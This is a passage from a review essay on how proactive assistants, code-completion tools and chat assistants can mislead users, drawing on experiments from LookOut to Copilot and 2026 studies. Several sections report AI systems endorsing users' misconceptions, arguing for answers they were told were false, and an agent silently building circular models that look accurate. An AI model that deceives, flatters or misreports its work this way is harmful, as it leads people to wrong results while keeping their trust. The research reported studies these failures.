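Another part of LookOut avoided the problem. To learn how long people like to read a message before they get an offer, it recorded cases in which users started the scheduling themselves, which the program's prompts could not have caused.

The same question arises with Priorities, a later system of Horvitz's that ranked incoming e-mail. According to The Economist, Priorities treated a message as important if the user replied immediately, and as unimportant if the user deleted it unopened. But it also decided which messages to announce with a chime or send to a pager. A chime makes a quick reply more likely, so the program may have rated some messages as important because it had drawn attention to them.

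Researchers have long known how to include a program's own actions in its model of the user. In *Who's Asking For Help?*, Hui and Boutilier (2006) designed a text-editing helper that modeled the effect its actions would have, given the user's current attitude. They used data from 45 people to build a realistic model, then tried four versions of the helper with four users, which is too few to show much. They wanted to suit the help to the person, but a model that includes the program's actions could also be made to count a followed tip as weaker evidence that the program's guess was right.

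Current assistants learn from much richer records. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian et al., 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant developed mainly at NVIDIA. Its Observer Agent, a language model, uses screenshots to record what the user is doing, what they probably want, and whether to offer help. Coco scores the decision to offer help as 1 if the user engages with the offer and 0 if the user rejects it. After a rejection, the model writes a corrected version of its output, but after an engagement it keeps the output unchanged, including its guess about what the user wanted. Coco then uses these records to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions.

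This works well when people reject bad offers. In one of the researchers' own deployments, Coco first learned that a visible "TODO" often meant an opportunity to help. By the fifth day it had learned to offer help while the user was filling in a "TODO" and to stay silent while the user was reading the document. But if someone follows a wrong suggestion, Coco has no rejection to learn from, and the wrong guess becomes an example of a correct one. The guess also goes into Coco's long-term memory, which the Observer Agent uses to interpret the next screenshots.

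Shao and colleagues correct for one effect of Coco's own behaviour. An assistant that learns only from responses to its offers might learn to avoid risk by staying silent, and then get less and less feedback. Coco therefore searches its records for times when it said nothing and the user later got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help, and counts these as missed opportunities. This makes Coco more likely to offer help, but the researchers describe no similar correction for people who engaged only because Coco had prompted them.

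In their tests with simulated users, rewriting one model's instructions raised the share of needs it detected from 17% to 49%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 5% to 25%. The simulated users would accept about 48% of its offers. With the invented figures used above, that share would be more than enough if wrong offers wasted only reading time, but too low if they diverted 40% of the people who got them for five minutes.

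Ten people also used Coco for a week at their own computers. Its average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 on a scale from 0 to 1. Welcome offers raise the score, while unwanted offers and missed needs lower it. An offer counted as welcome if the user gave it a thumbs-up. A thumbs-up is better evidence than a click, but people can approve of clear instructions before they find out that the instructions don't achieve what they wanted. The study did not measure whether participants finished their work sooner.

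The developers acknowledge that continual learning "may reinforce undesirable behavioral patterns", and recommend letting users inspect, correct or reset what the assistant has learned. This works only if the user notices that something has gone wrong. *ProAgent*, the assistant for smart glasses, also adapts to feedback over time, with the stated aim of reducing unnecessary interruptions.

A developer could measure an assistant's influence more directly by withholding some of its tips at random. In the chart example, 27 of every 100 users would open the chart menu without a tip, and 56 would open it with one. The comparison would show that the tip caused 29 of the 56 visits, even if the developer didn't know what the users wanted. A developer who looked only at the acceptance rate would credit the assistant with all 56. Of the 29 extra visits, 8 would come from people who wanted a chart and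 21 from people who didn't, but the developer would have to find out the users' goals to see that split.

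## Relevant and irrelevant tips compared in text-editor experiments

Three experiments published between 2001 and 2004 controlled which tips users received, comparing relevant tips with irrelevant ones and unrequested help with help on request. In each, people used an unfamiliar text editor while a hidden person played the assistant. Irrelevant tips irritated some participants, but the researchers found no loss of learning or speed. But the groups were small, and the designs left little chance for one wrong tip to lead to another.

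### Mackay's paired users

Mackay, in *Does Tutoring Really Have to be Intelligent?* (2001), tested whether a tip has to fit what the user is doing. The participants were six women with at least 18 months' professional experience of text editors and word processors. They learned only how to insert text, delete it and move the cursor. Then they worked for an hour a day over four days on sixteen repetitive jobs that could each be done with one or two commands. Mackay made the work tedious to give them a reason to learn the commands.

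In two of the three pairs, the researcher watched one user at a time. When a command would have helped that user, the researcher sent both women the same ready-made tip at the same moment, such as "To delete one line of text, press the PF3 key." The tip was chosen only for the woman being watched. After half an hour the two users switched roles, and the tips covered another set of commands. Each of these four users therefore had relevant tips about one set of commands, irrelevant tips about a second and none about a third. The remaining pair got random tips, and only in the first five minutes of the sessions on the second and third days.

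All six users learned most or all of the commands they had tips about, and few or none of the others. The relevance of the tips made no statistically significant difference to what users learned or to what they remembered a week later.

Relevance made a large difference to how users felt. They enjoyed the relevant tips and wanted to turn off the irrelevant ones. One user, whose tips stopped fitting her work, said the computer had liked her at first and then "seemed to get mad at me". Another, who started with irrelevant tips, thought the computer got much smarter during each session. The pair who got random tips at the start of a session did not comment on them, although those tips were no more relevant than the ones users disliked. This suggests that useless tips irritated users because they arrived in the middle of a job. Mackay concluded that designers might not need a clever program to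 choose the tips, as long as users could easily switch them off.

An experiment with four people can't settle whether relevance matters to learning, since only a very large effect would show up in such a small group. The users also learned nearly everything they had tips about, so relevant tips had little room to do better.

Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone (2004) raise a different objection in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Agent Competence on User Performance*, which is that tips meant for one member of a pair might by chance have suited the other. Both were doing the same repetitive jobs, so a tip about deleting a line could easily have reached someone who had lines to delete then or ten minutes later. The users' irritation suggests that most of the tips were useless when they arrived, but they may have been useful later.

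### Learning from a tip and being diverted by it

Mackay measured whether users could use a command later, while the Excel study raises the worry that a tip will divert users from their own task.

Suppose a user is moving a paragraph when the tip about deleting a line appears. She might read it, remember the key and carry on, having learned something in a few seconds. Or she might stop and practise on a few spare lines. That would take a minute or two, but she would probably remember the command better, so leaving her task would raise her score on a test of learning.

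Mackay's result doesn't contradict the Excel study, because someone who spends ten minutes in the wrong part of Excel may still learn a good deal about it. Mackay doesn't report how long the jobs took or whether users tried commands they had no use for, so the experiment can't show how much the tips diverted users.

### Unrequested tips that were right

Two experiments at Georgia Tech measured time. In *Be Quiet?* (2003), Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko gave 49 undergraduates a text editor with 18 commands, all key combinations, with no menus or working mouse. The students watched a training video and then edited a document printed on 25 pages. Each page marked one change to make, and the next page showed how the text should look afterward.

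Eighteen students had a reactive assistant, an animated face that answered spoken questions in a synthesised voice. Fifteen had a proactive version that also volunteered tips, and the other sixteen had a printed manual. The hidden operator could volunteer a tip only when the student was doing something the long way or when the next step was predictable, as pasting is after copying. The tips covered only five commands. The assistant could suggest each one at most once, and only if the student had not already used it or asked about it.

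Unlike the Excel experts, the operator knew the tasks, so the tips were generally right. The experiment therefore tested whether help does harm simply because it is unrequested, and found little sign that it does. Students took an average of 874 seconds with the proactive assistant, 869 with the reactive one and 805 with the manual, but the differences were not statistically significant. The proactive group pressed fewer keys (730, against 970 and 939 for the other groups), but individuals varied so much that this could have been chance. On a memory test afterwards, the three groups recalled between 10.8 and 12.1 of the 18 commands, which was not a significant difference either.

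The two assistants nearly tied, but the comparison is imprecise. A rough calculation from the published variance gives a margin of error of about two and a half minutes either way, on a task that took under fifteen minutes, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

The students' opinions were clearer. Twelve of the fifteen who got unrequested tips liked them, and one of the other three complained that the assistant "didn't do enough". The group strongly agreed that the tips were well timed. Only four of the eighteen with the reactive assistant liked the idea of adding such tips. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the paperclip had put them off, since every student knew it and the general opinion of it was bad. If so, people who expect to dislike unrequested advice may still welcome it when it fits what they are doing.

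### Tips that were wrong half the time

The 2004 experiment varied the quality of the help. Fifty-one undergraduates made 22 prescribed changes to a document, using a similar editor with 30 commands. Each student used one of five versions of the assistant, including one whose unrequested suggestions were irrelevant half the time. For example, if a student was deleting a line one character at a time, this version might explain how to move down a line instead of how to delete one.

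Xiao and colleagues also addressed their own objection to Mackay's design by checking each irrelevant suggestion against the list of edits, so that it would not help with a later edit. Everyone in the group got the irrelevant suggestions in the same random order.

| Version of the assistant | Correct answers | Relevant suggestions | Average time (seconds) | Average keystrokes | Rating of suggestions (1 to 7) |
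|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | all | all | 1,446 | 972 | 4.6 |
| Some wrong answers | 3 in 5 | all | 1,612 | 955 | 5.3 |
| Many wrong answers | half | all | 1,407 | 867 | 5.1 |
| Irrelevant suggestions | all | half | 1,414 | 843 | 4.2 |
| Competent, plus a help screen | all | all | 1,245 | 519 | 5.0 |

On average, students who got irrelevant suggestions finished 32 seconds sooner and pressed 129 fewer keys than those with the competent assistant. Neither difference was significant, so the results don't show that irrelevant suggestions help. They are also only weak evidence that such suggestions do no harm, because each group had about ten students and their times varied widely. By a rough calculation, the results are consistent with irrelevant suggestions slowing people by five minutes or speeding them up by six, in a task that took about 24 minutes.

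A small delay would have been almost impossible to detect because students' times differed by several minutes. Ten irrelevant suggestions from the assistant, each taking five seconds to hear and dismiss, would have added only 50 seconds.

Only the help screen, which listed all 30 commands, clearly affected performance. Students who had it used far fewer keystrokes than any other group. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the students being able to choose the kind of help they preferred. Another possibility is that the list showed them shortcuts they would not have thought to ask about.

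The group that got irrelevant suggestions rated them lowest, but the differences between groups were again not significant. Wrong answers to questions lowered the assistant's ratings more. The version that got half its answers wrong scored 4.6 for the usefulness of its answers, against 6.4 for the competent version. Students seem to have expected less of advice they hadn't asked for. One of them pointed out that neither a person nor a computer could always guess what someone was doing, and suggested that fumbling with the keys might have given the computer "the wrong impression".

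However, users' judgements are an uncertain guide to whether advice was wrong. Nine of the 31 students in the first three groups thought some suggestions were irrelevant, although the researchers had classed them all as relevant. Four of the nine said the advice came after they had already done the job the long way. Students who had received wrong answers also often denied it, and said they had phrased the question badly or not spoken clearly enough. Overall impressions may be an even poorer guide. In a later experiment, which also varied whether people could customise their assistant, the assistant's perceived quality had little or no effect on what people thought of it overall, according to Georgia Tech's project summary, *Experiments*.

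The researchers logged every keystroke but did not publish how often students acted on irrelevant suggestions, so it is unclear whether the suggestions diverted anyone. One student, who remarked, "Each time I didn't need that information, but it may be helpful", seems to have noted the tip and kept working. If most students did that, the experiment shows that irrelevant tips do little harm to people who ignore them, but it provides little evidence of how much they harm people who follow them, as the Excel subjects did.

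### Possible reasons for the difference from Excel

Several factors may explain why these experiments found less harm than the Excel study. No experiment has varied one factor while holding the others constant, so how much each matters is open to interpretation.

The editor users had very small goals, such as deleting a marked sentence. An instruction like that almost names the command, so the user can tell at once that a tip about moving down a line is irrelevant. In the 2003 experiment, users could also turn the page and compare their text with the correct result. The Excel subjects had set tasks too, and this was not enough to protect them from following wrong guesses, but a spreadsheet task can leave the user to work out the steps.

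A much later study supports the distinction between knowing the outcome and knowing the steps. Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, gave 16 people set tasks in PowerPoint and Excel, such as building an animated project timeline, with help from assistants based on the language model GPT-4. The participants knew what they had to produce, but many followed wrong instructions exactly, and nobody finished a task. One looked for a "ZigZag" menu item that did not exist. Two participants broke the work into steps, asked about each one separately and got the answers they needed. The comparison is loose, because these people had asked for the help and the instructions were longer. Still, it suggests that knowing the required result does little to protect people from wrong help if they don't know how to reach that result.

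Suggestions can slow people down even when they know exactly what they want to type. In *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption of Word Suggestions*, Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021) had 36 people copy set phrases and controlled how accurate the suggested words were. People used the suggestions more as accuracy rose, but they typed faster only at the highest accuracy, and then only on phones and tablets. In another copying experiment, *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (2016), suggestions slowed people down on average, although they preferred to have them. Someone copying a sentence is unlikely to be diverted into writing a different one, so people probably lost the time looking at the suggestions and deciding whether to use them, which is closer to interruption than to distraction.

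The wording of the tips may have helped too. The Georgia Tech assistant always used the form "To X press Y", as does Mackay's sample tip. As with the conditional phrasing that the Excel experts learned to use, users can see what the advice is for before they act on it. The form also has only one step, so a student who tried an irrelevant tip about moving down a line would have found the cursor one line lower and could have moved it straight back. The wording would help less if someone didn't know whether X was part of their task.

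The students also had little to explore, because the Georgia Tech editor had no menus or dialog boxes. In Excel, by contrast, a user who follows a tip into a dialog box finds a dozen more settings that may each look worth trying. The researchers had also asked the students to work as quickly as they could.

In these experiments, following a wrong tip did not lead to more like it. The 2004 experiment fixed the order of the irrelevant suggestions in advance, so a student's response could not change it. In the 2003 experiment, once a student had used a command, the assistant would not suggest it again. In Mackay's pairs, the researcher chose each tip by watching the user it was meant for, so the next tip did not depend on whether the other woman pressed PF3 out of curiosity. The Excel experts, by contrast, saw what their advice had led people to do and based their next advice on it.

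## Beginner programmers led off course by code suggestions

Accepting a wrong suggestion from a code-completion tool can change the next suggestion, unlike following a wrong tip in the text-editor experiments. Tools such as GitHub Copilot show a likely continuation of a program in grey text at the cursor. The programmer can accept it with Tab, reject it with Escape, or keep typing. Accepted code becomes part of the file, and the tool bases its next suggestion on the file.

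### Accepted code as context

Unlike Lumière/Excel, a completion tool doesn't need a list of problems that a user might have. Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2023) explain in *It's Weird that it Knows What I Want* that the language model behind Copilot continues whatever text it receives. The model therefore tends to produce code about as sophisticated as the code already in the file, and faulty code can lead it to add more faults.

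Suppose an assignment is to count the negative values in a list, and the tool suggests a line that adds each value to a total. A student who isn't sure how to begin accepts it. Programs with such a line usually go on to print a sum or an average, so the tool will probably suggest that next. Nothing in the file shows that the tool wrote the first line. The tool has no explicit estimate of the student's goal, but the result resembles the false confirmation calculated earlier for a Bayesian program, because the tool's own suggestion has become evidence for similar suggestions.

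Lumière/Excel gave evidence less weight as it aged, but an accepted line of code doesn't lose weight, so it can still shape suggestions half an hour later. The student has to notice that the line is wrong, but deleting it then also removes it from the context for the next suggestion, whereas users can rarely edit the profile that a help system keeps of them.

Programmers may not look very closely at suggested code. *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022) tracked the eyes of 15 students as they wrote a game, sometimes with Copilot and sometimes with a human partner. With Copilot, they looked at each word or symbol of code for an average of 585 milliseconds in total. With a partner, they looked for 696 milliseconds when the student was typing and 664 when the partner was. The difference is modest, and the averages cover all the code on the screen, including what the students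 wrote themselves.

A tool can also learn from acceptance more directly. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) analyses 66,329 interactions at a large technology company and finds that developers with a record of accepting suggestions were more likely to accept the next one. The paper proposes a filter that hides suggestions it predicts a developer will reject. This would help developers who reject most suggestions, but it would give little protection to a beginner who accepts nearly everything, because the filter would predict acceptance of the bad suggestions too.

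### Drifting from one suggestion to the next

In April 2022 Prather's team watched 19 first-year students use Copilot for the first time. The students were in the last week of an introductory C++ course. They had 30 minutes to write part of the game Minesweeper, a program that reads a grid and replaces each empty square with the number of mines around it. A researcher sat with one student at a time, took notes on what they did and said, and interviewed them afterwards.

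The researchers noticed two new patterns. In "shepherding", students spent most of their time trying to get Copilot to produce the code they thought they needed. In "drifting", students moved from one suggestion to the next without a direction of their own, slowly accepting each one, adapting it and then deleting it.

Thirteen of the 19 students deleted code they had just accepted, without changing it first. Prather and colleagues take this as a sign that beginners accept suggestions before reading them carefully. Accepting and then deleting a bad line wastes time, but the student has noticed the problem and the file is back where it was. Students who kept incorrect code and tried to adapt it were worse off, because each change took them further from a solution. The paper doesn't report how many students did this, or how many drifted, so the figure of 13 doesn't measure how many were badly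 lost.

One student accepted many suggestions that would not have helped solve the problem, yet said near the end that Copilot seemed to be "generating what I'm thinking". The student may have mistaken the tool's suggestions for their own ideas. This would be the opposite of the mistake in the Excel study, where the expert took the user's compliance for agreement.

Students had some reason to expect good advice. They were used to automated graders, whose feedback is normally correct, and one student worked for several minutes as though Copilot would also check the program. Other research at the time had found that Copilot's underlying model was correct about 70% to 80% of the time in introductory programming. Some of the unrequested code was also instructive, as Mackay's tips had been. Several students said they had just learned from Copilot's code about two-dimensional arrays, which their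 course had not yet covered.

The researchers made no screen or audio recordings, and first-time users may behave differently once they know the tool. The team's next study dealt with both weaknesses.

### Three students on the wrong problem

Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024), in *The Widening Gap*, gave 21 beginners 35 minutes to write a C++ program. It had to read whole numbers until the user entered zero, then report whether more were positive or negative. The students could use Copilot and the chat assistant ChatGPT, which their professor had used in class from the start, often pointing out bad answers. The researchers recorded the screen and tracked where each student looked. An automated grader tested each finished program.

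The student known as P21 read the problem and typed a comment describing the program. Copilot suggested five variables named "num1", "num2" and so on. P21 accepted them, but deleted the fifth because the sample input had four numbers, and said, "I'm guessing it's just four entries." P21 considered a loop, which would have handled a list of any length, but decided the program didn't need one. Instead, the student wrote the same check separately for each of the four variables, and Copilot filled in the condition each time.

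The program passed one of the grader's 25 tests. That test had only two numbers, from which P21 learned that the length could vary. P21 then tried to write a loop but got its condition wrong several times, once requiring a number to be both above and below zero. P21 finally asked ChatGPT what was wrong, ignored the explanation, copied the structure of ChatGPT's code and passed every test after about 25 minutes.

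Prather and colleagues blame Copilot for P21's idea of a fixed length. P21 wondered about the number of entries only after accepting the variables, which supports their explanation. But the sample input also suggested four entries, and the researchers noted that P21 had misunderstood the problem. P21's later trouble with the loop may only mean that P21 had not yet mastered loops, which the class had begun two weeks earlier.

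P11 started better, choosing a loop because the length of the list was unknown. Copilot then suggested a line inside the loop that added each number to a variable called "total", although the task was to count the numbers. The variable didn't exist yet, so P11 went back to the top of the program to create it and accepted Copilot's suggestion there too. P11 then decided to keep separate positive and negative totals, and accepted a block of code to print the result. The program now looked nearly complete, but it added the numbers instead of counting them.

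When the program ran forever, P11 asked ChatGPT for a hint and learned that the loop never read another number. P11 realized only on rereading the assignment that the program should count instead of add, and changed it. The program still gave wrong answers because the counters had no starting values. P11 asked ChatGPT again, and it recommended going back to adding the numbers. The researchers attribute this reply to earlier versions of the code in the conversation, which still contained the bad line P11 had removed from the file. The session took 21 minutes.

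P4, by contrast, started on the wrong problem before Copilot suggested any code for it. After reading the assignment twice, P4 still set out to count even and odd numbers. Copilot had offered only generic conditions at that point, so P4 typed the test for even numbers unaided and added variables for the two counts. Copilot then suggested long blocks of code for the even-or-odd problem. P4 accepted them and soon had an almost complete solution to it.

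P4's even-or-odd program failed the tests, but because it looked nearly finished, P4 searched for small faults. P4 asked ChatGPT about absolute values, gave a variable its missing starting value and adjusted the spacing of the output. P4 saw that the assignment was about positive and negative numbers only after rereading it yet again. Copilot kept suggesting even-or-odd code while P4 made the changes, and P4 even began typing the old conditions again out of habit. After that rereading, P4 needed less than three more minutes to write the correct program, out of nearly 23 in total.

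Copilot correctly guessed what P4 was trying to do, but P4 had misread the assignment, and the suggestions seemed to confirm that reading. A better guess about P4's intentions would not have helped, since P4 needed a tool that compared the program with the assignment, which was in a browser window.

A controlled experiment suggests that chatbots do harm when they agree with beginners' misconceptions. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had 24 students with little experience of machine learning repair two faulty programs. Each student used one chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and another that corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, students gave up fewer misconceptions, spent more time on unhelpful advice and got worse results. Yet 71% of them noticed no difference between the two chatbots.

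### Who struggled, and who finished

Ten of the 21 students in *The Widening Gap* had metacognitive difficulties, meaning trouble judging their own understanding or progress. An earlier study had already described five of the kinds, such as refusing to abandon a wrong solution because it seems nearly done. *The Widening Gap* adds three that it links to AI tools: losing concentration because of constant suggestions, being misled by the tool, and falling behind in the course without realising it.

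| | Ten students with difficulties | Eleven students without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| Average share of Copilot suggestions accepted | 32.5% | 25.1% |
| Lowest and highest share accepted | 17% and 53% | 10% and 33% |

The average time for all 21 students was 17.1 minutes. The table uses the paper's figures for each student. The paper's own averages for acceptance are slightly further apart, at 34.1% and 24.5%, but they match the individual figures only if P1, who had five difficulties and ran out of time, is counted as having had none.

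Students who had difficulties did not usually accept many suggestions. Four of the ten accepted 22% or fewer, which is below the average for students without difficulties. But the only two students whom the researchers classed as misled, P11 and P21, accepted 37% and 46%, more than any student without difficulties.

Students who had more of the new, AI-related difficulties tended to take longer, and the correlation was strong (r = 0.73, where 1 would be perfect). This doesn't show that the tools slowed students down. Students with lower grades took longer and also had more of the new difficulties, so a weak grasp of programming could explain both. A longer session also gives observers more time to spot a difficulty. The researchers judged only two students to have been misled, so the difficulties in this correlation were mostly lost concentration and falling behind.

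The paper is also inconsistent about which students had which difficulty. For seven students, the table lists "progression" (falling behind) while the heading in the text says "interruption", or the reverse. For example, the text describes P4 telling Copilot to shut up, but the table records P4 as falling behind. This shouldn't affect the correlation, because each of the seven has one new difficulty either way. But it means we can't reliably tell from the paper how many students the suggestions interrupted.

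Despite these problems, 20 of the 21 students finished a working program. In the earlier study, which used the same problem and time limit before such tools existed, 11 of 31 students failed. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although the two groups came from different classes. Prather and colleagues believe that the nine struggling students who finished would not have done so alone. P21 lost time to a bad suggestion from one tool, then got a working program from another.

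However, the students who finished did not always understand what they had done. One student who passed every test had asked the researcher, "How does a loop stop?" Most of the ten who struggled with AI seemed to think they understood more than they did, whereas the students who failed in the earlier study knew that they couldn't solve the problem.

### Knowing what to ignore

The students who did well with Copilot saw bad suggestions too. P2 accepted only two of 20 suggestions and finished in under seven minutes. P19 accepted a third of the suggestions, including an entire loop, and finished in five minutes. P19 had already named variables for the current number, the positive count and the negative count, so the file described the right program before Copilot added anything. P19 also checked the loop against the assignment before accepting it.

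Accepted code can also help a student, because a first line, good or bad, makes suggestions of the same quality more likely. Beginners are therefore most at risk of being misled at the start, when the file contains little information about the task and they know least about what it should contain.

Prather and colleagues explain the difference with the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's idea of "negative expertise", or knowledge of what doesn't work. An experienced programmer has seen many programs fail and can quickly dismiss a poor suggestion. A beginner has to work out what the code does before deciding whether to keep it, and may lose track of their own plan in the meantime. P21 described having a vague thought that a suggestion "just blows away".

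The study gives examples of this skill but doesn't measure it separately. The fast students also had a plan, and someone with a plan can reject a suggestion simply because it doesn't fit the plan. To separate the skill from the effect of having a plan, researchers would have to show every student the same wrong suggestions.

### Planted mistakes and newer models

Current models make far fewer errors on introductory exercises than the tools in these studies did, so researchers who want to see how beginners respond to wrong code have started to insert it deliberately.

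For *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), Hutchison, Patel and colleagues built Clover, a code completion tool that uses Google's Gemini 3 model. Clover suggests one line at a time and occasionally suggests a line that deliberately conflicts with what the student is doing, for example by reducing a counter by one when it should go up. The researchers analysed data from 55 first-year students, who had an hour for a standard exercise and did not know Clover did this. Each conflicting line served as a check, which a student failed by accepting the line without immediately changing or deleting it.

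Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key also failed more checks, with a correlation of 0.73. (The correlation in *The Widening Gap* has the same value by coincidence.) Accepting more suggestions could produce this correlation even if the students didn't differ in judgement. A student who accepts 80% of suggestions without reading them will accept about 80% of the wrong ones, while a student who accepts 10% at random will accept about 10% of the wrong ones. A better test would compare how often each student accepted wrong and right suggestions, which Hutchison and colleagues don't do.

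Failed checks correlated only weakly with the number of tests a student's program passed (−0.17). One likely reason is that students could fix the errors later. For example, a counter that runs backwards gives an obviously wrong answer, and students can fix it by changing two characters. The study doesn't report whether accepting a planted line made the following suggestions worse, so it measures only the first step of the loop.

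A much larger classroom study suggests that beginners handle small faults well when they know to expect them. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 917 students in an introductory course at the University of Auckland. The students described a program in words, and GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, wrote it. If the program passed the tests, the system usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug, such as a loop that started one place too late. The students had been told to expect mistakes, and they could see which test had failed.

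When the first program a student received had a planted bug, about 90% of students fixed it with their next step, compared with 51% when the program failed without a planted bug. Part of this gap comes from the design. The system planted bugs only after the model had solved the problem once, so a student who asked again would probably get another correct program. Among students who edited the code by hand, the gap was smaller but still large, at 92% against 63%.

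The unplanted failures often came from the student's own description. In one example, a student asked for part of a list in reverse order when the task was to sort it. The model wrote what the student asked for, and no small repair would have made the program correct. Fixing a planted bug typically took a change of four characters, compared with 24 for the others. Pădurean and colleagues warn against treating this comparison as proof that one kind of bug is harder. Still, the pattern fits P4's session, in which failing tests showed that something was wrong but not that the whole program solved the wrong problem.

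### Experts and beginners with an AI agent

Newer tools can write an entire analysis instead of just the next line, which leaves the user with more to check. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use Copilot as an agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight reported substantial experience of data science and 12 reported less. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company.

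The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions made clear. Without intervention, the agent tended to invent a "likely to leave" label from some of the data, then use the same data to predict the label. A model built this way scores above 90% accuracy, but it has only learned the rule the agent used to create the label. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this fault.

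None of the novices noticed that their model was circular, and only two of the eight experts did. On questions about what they had built, experts scored an average of 51% and novices 22%. Yet three of the experts scored zero. They had left almost everything to the agent, so their ability to recognize bad work didn't help them. One of them passed the work to three further agents and ran out of time before looking at the result.

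Checking also took time. Participants who understood their work well completed about 30% of the task on average, and the others about 76%. The company gave job applicants several days for the same exercise, so the short session probably exaggerated this trade-off between understanding and completion. With more time, the careful participants might have finished, while those who had accepted a circular model would have had no obvious reason to revisit it. One expert who understood everything but finished very little said, "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it."

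How code is presented can also influence experts. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, asked 173 programmers to attempt a problem alone, then showed them an AI solution with or without explanatory comments. The comments affected how much of the solution people adopted, regardless of their expertise. That may be sensible, since comments make code easier to check, but a confidently worded comment can also misdescribe the code below it.

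### Dependence over a whole project

The students described so far worked on short exercises. Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, studied 43 senior students who used AI while working in teams on a web application for a semester. In surveys and group discussions, some students described first letting the AI make design decisions and then letting it write code they could no longer evaluate. When they got stuck in a program they had created but didn't understand, they turned to the AI even more.

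In this version of the loop, the tool builds on the code the student has accepted, and the student then needs the tool to explain or change that code. P4 could recover by rereading a short assignment and rewriting a few lines, but a team with months of unfamiliar code cannot recover as easily.

Some students regained control by learning the technologies involved and changing how they worked. For example, they started a new chat when the AI went off track. This clears the earlier conversation, which had preserved P11's discarded line, but leaves any faulty code in the project. The students also said they relied on AI because of tight deadlines and unfamiliar technology. The study had no comparison group, so Cassee and colleagues can't separate the effect of those pressures from that of the accumulated code.

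## Chat assistants that stay wrong

Experiments with chat assistants suggest that people learn to ignore bad advice only if something shows them that the earlier advice was wrong, and trying the advice often doesn't show them this. A user who has lost three afternoons to an assistant's wrong guesses may therefore follow a fourth, despite having good reason to ignore it.

### Five conversations with one adviser

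Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

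In most conditions the adviser was a language model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. The first four conversations gave it a track record that was perfect for some participants, mixed for others and entirely bad for the rest. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did.

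The table shows the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, by how often the adviser had been right in the first four.

| Experiment and adviser | Participants | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chat assistant | 123 | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: chat assistant | 128 | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
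| 3: chat assistant | 106 | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: chat assistant | 97 | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | 103 | yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | 114 | no | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: chat assistant | 140 | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human adviser | 123 | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about, so they gave up little by switching. Even so, 61% sided with an assistant they had just seen get all four previous answers wrong, compared with the roughly 40% the researchers estimate would have switched by chance.

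In the third experiment, a harder test of the assistant's influence, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer to the fifth question, which was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). With feedback, 67% of participants gave up their correct answer if the assistant had been right before, and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

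Feedback seems to have more than halved reliance on the bad assistant, but it also increased reliance on the good one, which made that assistant's single wrong answer more harmful. The good assistant had disagreed with the people it misled on only two earlier questions, and feedback had shown that they were wrong both times. Switching to its answer was arguably a sound strategy, even though the answer turned out to be wrong.

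The bad assistant disagreed with participants only when they were right, and agreed with both of their mistakes. Someone who never saw the correct answers might well have taken that agreement as a sign of competence.

### Noticing an error without drawing a conclusion

Participants without feedback could sometimes recognise bad arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they gave in 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Yet those who had talked to the bad assistant were no more sceptical of it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

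Participants sometimes judged an assistant's reliability correctly but did not act on that judgement. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most of them followed it anyway. In the second, they correctly judged that the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes than the other two, but they followed all three about equally often. A survey of trust alone could therefore miss a good deal of over-reliance.

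Across the third experiment, chats persuaded 42% of participants on the final question, while one-line hints that simply stated an answer persuaded 17%. A good record made both kinds of advice more persuasive by a similar proportion, so people apparently don't need a conversation to learn which adviser to follow. They do seem to need one to spot a false claim, because true hints were no more persuasive than false ones.

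These results don't transfer directly to help systems. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for a fixed answer, whereas a real one usually errs by accident and may change its position. Most participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one American university, the researchers paid nobody for accuracy, and the average conversation in the first experiment lasted just over a minute. Participants also knew exactly what question they were trying to answer, so the assistant's wrong answers about the Earth and the billiard ball couldn't come from a wrong guess about what they wanted to know.

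### Aversion and appreciation

Earlier research on machine advice had produced mixed findings. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) described "algorithm aversion", in which people abandon a machine adviser after seeing it make a mistake, while Logg and colleagues (2019) described "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

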